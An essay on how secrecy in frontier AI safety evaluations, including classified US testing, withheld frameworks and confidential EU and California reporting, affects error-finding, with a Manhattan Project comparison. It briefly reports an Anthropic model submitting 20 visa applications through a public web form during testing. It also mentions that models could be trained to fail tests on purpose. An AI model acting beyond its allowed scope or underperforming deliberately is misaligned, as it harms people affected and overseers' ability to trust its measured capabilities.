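# How safety evaluation knowledge accumulates when results about advanced AI are kept secret

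## What does safety knowledge need in order to accumulate?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers, government institutes, and independent nonprofits run these evaluations on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to use.

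AI evaluation is a young field. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A young field learns largely from its own mistakes. Most sciences make theirs in public, but AI evaluation does so only in part, because companies withhold some results and governments classify others, making it illegal for anyone without official authorization to see them. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked under such rules since the 1940s, so their experience is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether a technical field can keep learning in secret.

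### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for such a group, so a model that gave them doctoral-level advice on it would be worrying. Evaluators derive a measurable skill from this scenario, in this case troubleshooting virology experiments, and choose test items to represent it.

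Safety knowledge also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, a web search or more time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group with ten government members, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that poor elicitation can make evaluators badly misjudge a model. They may miss abilities it has, or overrate it if they refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score. The network therefore advises them to split the questions into separate sets for first experiments, tuning and the final score.

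The evaluators then grade the answers, calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the threshold is 60%, the score of human novices. The evaluators state in advance that a model scoring lower very probably lacks the capability, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real bench work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the capability, and it calls for further testing. Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

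An organisation can keep any one of these parts secret and publish the rest, and the loss to an outsider differs each time.

| Part withheld | What an outsider can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Judge whether the test concerns a realistic danger |
| Test items | Find faulty questions and wrong answer keys |
| Elicitation | Repeat the test, or tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Score | Follow the change from one model to the next |
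| Threshold | Know whether a score is reassuring, or whether the line moved afterwards |
| Grounds for the decision | See how much the evaluation counted |

### Four needs

For safety knowledge to accumulate, people have to find errors in it, compare results, remember what they found and teach it to newcomers.

Errors in evaluations are easy to miss. A model may look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment, and score well without solving the tasks. A company hosting the model may serve a degraded version, which lowers the score. Neither error is visible in the average score. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts and to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published evaluations, which is possible only if someone has published results.

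Scores can be compared only when readers know how each was produced. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks with different scaffolds, the software that organises a model's planning and use of tools. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. If two laboratories each tested a model with their own scaffold and published only the scores, even the smaller gap would be enough to reverse the models' ranking.

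Accumulating safety knowledge depends on routine record-keeping. The International Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs, the exact versions of the model and the test code, and a list of the settings they tried and dropped, with reasons. Without that list, the next team will spend weeks on the same dead ends.

Teaching evaluators through written guidance is harder. The network wrote its guidance for independent evaluators, many of them new to the work, but it doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, which both take a good deal of judgement. People usually learn judgement by working beside someone who has it and by seeing real cases, including ones that went wrong.

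### How open science meets the needs, and where it fails

Open science relies on publication, replication (asking the same question again with new data) and what the sociologist Robert Merton called organized scepticism. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes this as one of four norms that scientists treat as binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in Merton's sense, makes findings the common property of the scientific community, and he called secrecy "the antithesis" of this norm. Disinterestedness holds private motives in check. Organized scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and logic with detachment, even when a belief is widely respected.

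Merton also explained that scientists comply because recognition is the only property they keep in a discovery, and it comes with publication. Henry Cavendish earned admiration for his talent but disapproval for leaving important findings unpublished. Publication serves all four needs, because a stranger can challenge a published result, compare it with another, find it decades later or learn the method from it.

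In the essay, Merton thought fraud in science was rare. He found no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, so he credited the scrutiny of fellow experts. He expected experts to abuse their authority more when they deal mainly with laypeople and qualified colleagues cannot check them. An evaluator is in that position when it assures the public that a model is safe based on evidence that no outside specialist may see.

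Scientific practice falls well short of the norms Merton described. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a project in which 865 researchers checked social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Other researchers could reproduce the result at least approximately in 91% of cases when the original authors had shared both data and code, but in 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful authors may be more likely to share, so openness may not explain the whole difference. Replication succeeded for 49% of 164 papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* reports that most replication teams had samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. Many of these findings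 had been published for years before anyone tried to replicate them.

Published research on AI has similar faults. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of those they could read in full, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether that ability was on or off. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available to the public at the time. Developers' own reports have gaps too. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which used a public test of laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not compare the new scores with the old ones without a full account of the changes.

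Secret evaluation should therefore be compared with open evaluation as people actually practise it, which is often careless. Unlike with secret work, though, outsiders can notice carelessness in an open paper.

### Reasons for secrecy

Organisations withhold results for several reasons, and these do not justify the same amount of silence.

The most serious reason for keeping results secret is the information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, since a capable reader may only need to learn that something is possible. Drawing attention to the most potent of many facts that are already public can also help an attacker, who would otherwise have to search for it. AI evaluations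 can produce all three kinds of hazard: a model's correct answer to a dangerous question, the knowledge that a certain style of prompting works, or a ranking of the attacks at which models do best.

Developers may also keep results secret because they fear theft. A rival company or a foreign state could use a detailed account of a developer's security weaknesses to steal the model itself. Another reason is commercial advantage, which a developer can lose without anyone breaking the law. An elicitation method that raises scores on dangerous tasks may well raise them on profitable ones, and competitors would copy it if they could read about it. Developers may also want to avoid embarrassment or liability, since a bad result can drive away customers or come up in a lawsuit.

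Bostrom's broad catalogue of information hazards includes hazards from enemies, hazards to intellectual property and hazards of embarrassment. Bostrom classifies these harms but expressly does not weigh them against the benefits of information. A company can therefore call almost any awkward fact an information hazard in this sense, and the label alone doesn't show whether secrecy is justified without asking who would be harmed. McCaslin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for details that could help malicious people misuse an AI system. It is in this narrower sense that an information hazard is a strong reason for secrecy.

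The law already distinguishes to some extent between reasons for secrecy. *California SB 53* (2025), which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents, lets them remove passages where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The developer must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and readers have only the developer's description by which to judge a removal.

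Another reason for secrecy is that test questions can leak into the material companies use to train their models. Later models can then score well because they have seen the questions, a problem evaluators call contamination. Defense One (2026) reported that NIST's testing programme, AITE, tests models on blind data that is not intended for training. Keeping test questions private is ordinary good practice, and it doesn't require keeping the scores or methods secret.

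How much to withhold, and for how long, depends on the reason for secrecy. A protocol for enhancing a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, whereas a prompting trick loses its commercial value once competitors find it. The reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues lets a developer black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in a sample question while still showing how difficult the question is. For other sensitive details, it suggests that the developer disclose them to an independent body, which then attests to them in the published report. Withholding results to avoid embarrassment does the most damage to learning, because the results that embarrass an organisation often correct something it said earlier. However, Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee in which publishing detailed transcripts seemed to stifle dissent. This supports letting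 people disagree in private before they report, but not withholding the finding itself.

### An invented case: from 12% to 40%

In a hypothetical case, five organisations test the same frontier model on 100 tasks that stand in for a dangerous skill. They use similar prompts and tools, and each gets a score of about 12%. All five treat anything below 20% as evidence that the model lacks the skill. Then one of them, Evaluator A, improves its elicitation, and the score rises to 40%. A keeps the improvement secret, so the other four go on reporting about 12% and calling the model safe.

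The model is the same as before. The mistake is to infer "it cannot do this" from "it scored 12%", and only A's staff know that the inference is wrong. Error-finding has therefore failed in the sense that matters, because the people making the error never heard that A had found it. Their agreement makes things worse, because four matching results look like replication even though they all share the same flaw.

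Comparisons between models also fail. Suppose that the next model scores 35% with A's method and 15% with the common one. The danger has fallen according to A's figures and risen according to everyone else's, although each organisation has accurately reported what it measured. An official who sees both sets of figures but not the methods has no way to choose between them.

People inside A can still remember and teach what they learned, as long as A keeps its records and staff. New evaluators elsewhere learn the weaker method as the normal way to run the test.

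What A should do depends on why it kept quiet. If describing the improved method would come close to teaching people how to misuse the model, A could publish the 40% figure and withhold the method. That would end the false reassurance, but the other four still could not measure their next model properly, and would-be misusers would learn that a better method exists. If the method is valuable but not dangerous, A could share it with the others under a confidentiality agreement. If A kept quiet because it had declared the model safe at 12%, the silence does not benefit the public.

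Real tests have produced jumps of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the company Irregular to test how models did on hacking tasks when they could work for much longer, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's own illustration, which is close to the invented case, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold.

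Unlike Evaluator A, AISI published the finding and asked others to state their limits. Any evaluator who read it could raise the budget and test again. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, describes a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded a failure each time, and a reader who did not know about the limit would have attributed those failures to the model rather than the budget.

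## Which AI evaluation results are secret today, and who decides?

AI companies run most tests of frontier models themselves and choose what to publish. CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that works with companies under voluntary agreements, has been the main government tester in the United States. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The public had no right to those results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI still published some reports. In June 2026 those reports stopped, and President Trump ordered a new, classified testing process in which an intelligence agency has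 the final say.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up the new system. The NSA, part of the Department of War, breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. The three bodies only have to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

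They had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, roughly how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order provides no appeal, and under section 5 it creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

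Under the order, officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define "appropriate" or set a deadline, and it is unclear who decides. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office assumes that the NSA director decides. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without seeing the score or the tasks behind it.

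The rest of section 3 is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners", with rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and they can help choose the partners who receive it early. That release may come well before the public gets the model, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The government cannot use the section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

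Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the designation itself is not voluntary, because the NSA makes it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). His objection is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test without anyone's help. To test an unreleased model, the NSA needs the developer's cooperation, so a company that refuses could probably avoid designation until launch.

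The classified process covers only hacking skills. Section 3 doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, or whether a model deceives its users. The order set up a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The instruction reportedly came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

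Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help later researchers. The letter cites two CAISI evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which found serious security weaknesses. Reports like these gave American businesses a reason to avoid a product and let outside researchers challenge the findings. Keeping a Chinese model's weaknesses secret has a less obvious benefit for US security, unless the report would also reveal how CAISI tests.

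By November the pause had lasted five months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a centre with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was fired in April after only days in the job, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was filling in. The centre had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

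Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing an altered finding.

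### The framework that only participants can read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. An official replied that the administration would not necessarily broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified".

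Companies reviewed the framework in Washington the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. Uninvited companies and US allies had to guess what it said. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

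On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued four parts of the government on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group accepts that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but objects to the executive branch choosing, without outside oversight, which companies may release products and which customers get early access.

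The first documents arrived within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they disclosed almost nothing except the identities of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused that as well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the accompanying index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing it. There were 30 records, 60 pages in all:

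- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority.
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

If Bot Mutiny, a small site, describes this list correctly, officials were clearing partners for a covered model five weeks before the date on the framework, so the system seems to have been running before its rules were final.

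The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security information, writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps someone classified it later, or only parts of it are sensitive. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

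### How far the NSA's role goes

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that, even before the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed about who should test models. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that Kosiba did not name the companies involved or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased system. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

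The NSA uses these models too. Defense One cited New York Times reporting that the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos on US military networks and studying how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that hopes to use a model for hacking has a reason to keep secret how well it hacks, whatever the risk to the public.

The London newspaper City AM reported in September that the US government had asked AI companies to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. This would fit the order's wording if the institute counts as a trusted partner, because the government's 30 days come before partners get access. The British institute publishes some of its methods and findings. If it receives models later, it has less time before launch to find mistakes in the American assessment.

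*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, gives the boldest account of the NSA's role. It says that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". It doesn't name the models or any source for this, or explain what a rejection involves. It also describes a request that companies pause work on the mathematics behind encryption, the subject of a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI the day before. The headline of Wheatley (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, presents the request as an instruction.

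The claim about rejected models rests on unnamed sources, but it is plausible. In June the government openly put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. According to Forlini, this effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. So the government can stop a model without relying on section 3. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. If VandeHei is right, evaluators outside government have also lost access to some of the most useful cases in the field, those in which a test result stopped a release.

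### Security reasons and objections

The government has a strong reason to keep its hacking tests secret. A detailed result would show an attacker which model to steal or misuse, and for which kind of attack. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass them, or to fail them if it wanted to avoid designation. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work on encryption. The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, because each partner holds a powerful model before the public does and is an obvious target for thieves. The government itself says it withholds the names because it drew them from confidential customer lists.

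Another argument for using an intelligence agency is that, according to VandeHei, only the NSA has the skills and staff to attack the best models in tests and handle a sudden encryption crisis. Its specialists already work with classified tools and could compare a model's methods with techniques unknown to civilian evaluators. Even Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, called the NSA's expertise critical.

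Critics from several political camps object for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to regulate such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller companies are unhappy because they don't know the thresholds or the list of partners, so they cannot plan for a review as their larger rivals can. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" does not help anyone distinguish an implementation error from an unforeseeable problem with the model. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

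The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would become a target. Secrecy from the public does not reduce that risk, and it may delay the discovery of a theft.

Security is a convincing reason to keep the test tasks, the detailed scores and the partners' names secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules. According to the order, the framework should cover who gets access, for how long and under what confidentiality terms, and none of that would help anyone break into a network. The government could also publish the number of models it has assessed and the procedure for disputing a result, if there is one. The seven pages may contain something more dangerous, and the lawsuit matters partly because a judge can read them privately and decide whether they do.

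### What companies report in confidence

Section 3 leaves disclosure up to developers. The European Union and California require some reporting by law but keep much of it from the public.

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and, normally before it puts a model on the market, a Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, an account of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

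That is nearly everything a reader needs to find an error in a test, but the readers are officials, and the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The public gets a summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may first remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. AI Office staff could therefore notice that one company's elicitation is much better than another's, yet have little freedom to tell the second company why.

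California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes stronger duties to publish. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact these documents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including models that the public may not know exist. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

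These confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents so that no company can be identified. The public will be able to learn how often incidents happen, but little about how a particular company's tests missed a problem.

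The federal government made its own reporting demand in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story, and *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) summarised it. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. Officials processed none of them. A White House task force then declared that all AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, but it did not specify a penalty. Anthropic published an account of the incidents but did not name the affected systems.

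Where these duties don't apply, companies decide who sees their unpublished results. Some let METR, an independent nonprofit, review them, and there are proposals to place independent assessors inside the companies.

### "Born secret"

Ordinary classification requires an official to act. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. That includes the NSA's benchmark scores but normally not the results of a company's own hacking tests, which the company can publish unless it has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

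Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and the production of the nuclear material they need. Unless the government has declassified it, information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The government has applied this to private work, as in 2001, when the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

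On a literal reading, the definition also covers what an AI model writes. If a model trained only on public papers combined them into a workable warhead design, the design would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, even if no official had seen it and nobody had leaked anything. The company and the user would not automatically be criminals, because the Act's main penalties for disclosure apply to someone who intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who has reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. The government can also ask a court to block publication.

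It is uncertain how far courts would uphold the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech, and courts have not settled how it applies to text without a human author.

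Under this doctrine, someone without a clearance who writes a hard question about warhead design and saves the correct answer may have created a classified document. They also cannot easily check the answer, because government experts will not confirm or deny such details to outsiders, so an error in the answer key could go uncorrected for years. Companies therefore depend on the government to test their models for nuclear weapons risks. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, test a Claude model in a classified setting. Anthropic announced the test but did not publish the detailed findings.

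| Type of result | Who holds it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA cyber benchmark scores | NSA and partner agencies | Cleared officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Reviews under the August framework | US government | Officials and, on undisclosed terms, developers |
| CAISSI evaluations since June 2026 | CAISSI | Other federal agencies; no public reports |
| Model Reports under the EU Code | Developer and AI Office | AI Office staff; the public gets a summary at most |
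| Risk assessments of internal use in California | Developer and Office of Emergency Services | State officials, and federal agencies if the office passes them on |
| Nuclear weapons tests of AI models | Energy Department | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| A company's other unpublished tests | Developer | Staff, and outsiders the company chooses |

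## Did compartmentalization make nuclear weapons work safer?

The Atomic Energy Act built on habits that the US Army had formed during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the programme that made the first atomic bombs. To protect the bomb from spies, he relied on compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that each person knew only what their own task required. The best evidence that this policy endangered workers comes from a uranium plant in Tennessee. The Castle Bravo test of 1954, a famous miscalculation in a secret programme, is weaker evidence because recent work has discredited the usual explanation for the error.

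### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's exception

The civilian agencies that first ran uranium research had required compartmentalization since 1940, mostly in laboratories, and the Army extended it to almost everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes the basic rules. A person could have classified information only if the job required it, and then only the amount "necessary for him to execute his function". Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers divided up the blueprints of production plants so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole. They also spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers to hide what the materials were for.

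Laboratories needed written agreements before they could exchange results. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only data that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and ruled out some subjects, including the timetable and the reactors that would produce plutonium. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Within weeks Oppenheimer was worried that these channels were inadequate.

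Some scientists thought the policy was seriously harming the project. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining of having to do an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the policy had delayed the project by 18 months. He thought people would have realised sooner that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs if the relevant facts had not been split between compartments. His figure is hard to check, and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics.

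Los Alamos was created partly to bring scattered work together. David Hawkins, the laboratory's wartime historian, wrote that the lack of a single organisation in one place had seriously hampered even the early work on the bomb's nuclear specifications (quoted in Los Alamos Science, 1983). Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at the laboratory talk freely to one another, and in return he accepted tight controls on what left the site. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, by June 1943 he had opened written material to anyone who could work more effectively, or keep secrets more easily, by reading it. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before they spoke.

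Los Alamos soon held a technical colloquium every week. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer considered such meetings essential for solving difficult problems. He also told Groves that they were good for morale. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project, and they compromised by admitting staff scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

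In *Los Alamos From Below*, his reminiscences of the war years, the physicist Richard Feynman describes some of the people this exception left out. The Army had picked young men with engineering ability to run the IBM machines that calculated how a bomb would explode. Nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission from the security office for Feynman to explain the work to them. They began working nights without supervision and inventing better procedures, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

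The lecture was probably not the only reason the team improved. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the group, and the team also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. But one of their inventions suggests that understanding the work helped. They noticed that a mistake on one punched card spread only to neighbouring cards at each step, so they could recalculate a small deck around it instead of starting again. Someone who saw only meaningless numbers would have had a hard time finding that shortcut.

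### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. *Inside Oak Ridge* reports that very few of the 75,000 people there knew what they were helping to make. According to Feynman, senior staff knew they were separating uranium but didn't know how the bomb worked.

The danger was discovered because of a different problem. Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but he eventually went. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they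 said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

Army officers had considered the risk. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, so they concluded that it was safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. A chain reaction in water therefore needs much less material. Feynman first says less than a tenth as much, then corrects himself to a hundredth. The main danger was a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby, though Feynman and Segrè both speak of an explosion.

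Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another stack on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so staff could not judge the safety of each stack separately.

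The immediate remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give staff these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding how they worked. He added, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

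Feynman then explained neutrons to engineers who had heard none of it before, although it was elementary at Los Alamos. They set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plants. When Feynman returned a few months later, they had designed a new plant so that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount of uranium build up. Feynman could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, hoping to find out whether it was a valve at all. The engineers traced the pipes and told him they had missed that valve.

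Because of secrecy, the physicists at Los Alamos who understood slow neutrons did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. The people at Oak Ridge knew where the boxes were but had not been told why it mattered. The officers in between had one correct number and did not know the conditions under which it held. The four evaluators in the invented case made a similar mistake when they relied on a score of 12% without knowing that it depended on weak elicitation. A list of rules would have dealt with the boxes and tanks that Feynman had seen at Oak Ridge, but the explanation also let the engineers deal with evaporators and valves in a building that did not yet exist.

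This is Feynman's own account, told long after the war, and he is its hero. His claim that the plant "would have blown up" is a guess about an accident that never happened. Still, the physics is sound, and the officers made the mistake one would expect from people given a quantity without the theory behind it.

However, knowing the physics was not enough to keep people safe. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes two fatal accidents inside Los Alamos, where scientists shared knowledge openly and understood chain reactions better than almost anyone. Harry Daghlian, in August 1945, and Louis Slotin, in May 1946, received lethal doses of radiation during experiments with nuclear material close to the point of a sustained chain reaction. Between the two accidents, the laboratory had abolished the post of Laboratory Safety Engineer in a reorganisation. After Slotin's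 death, it stopped the experiments and introduced an elaborate system of remote control to keep people away from the material.

### Castle Bravo

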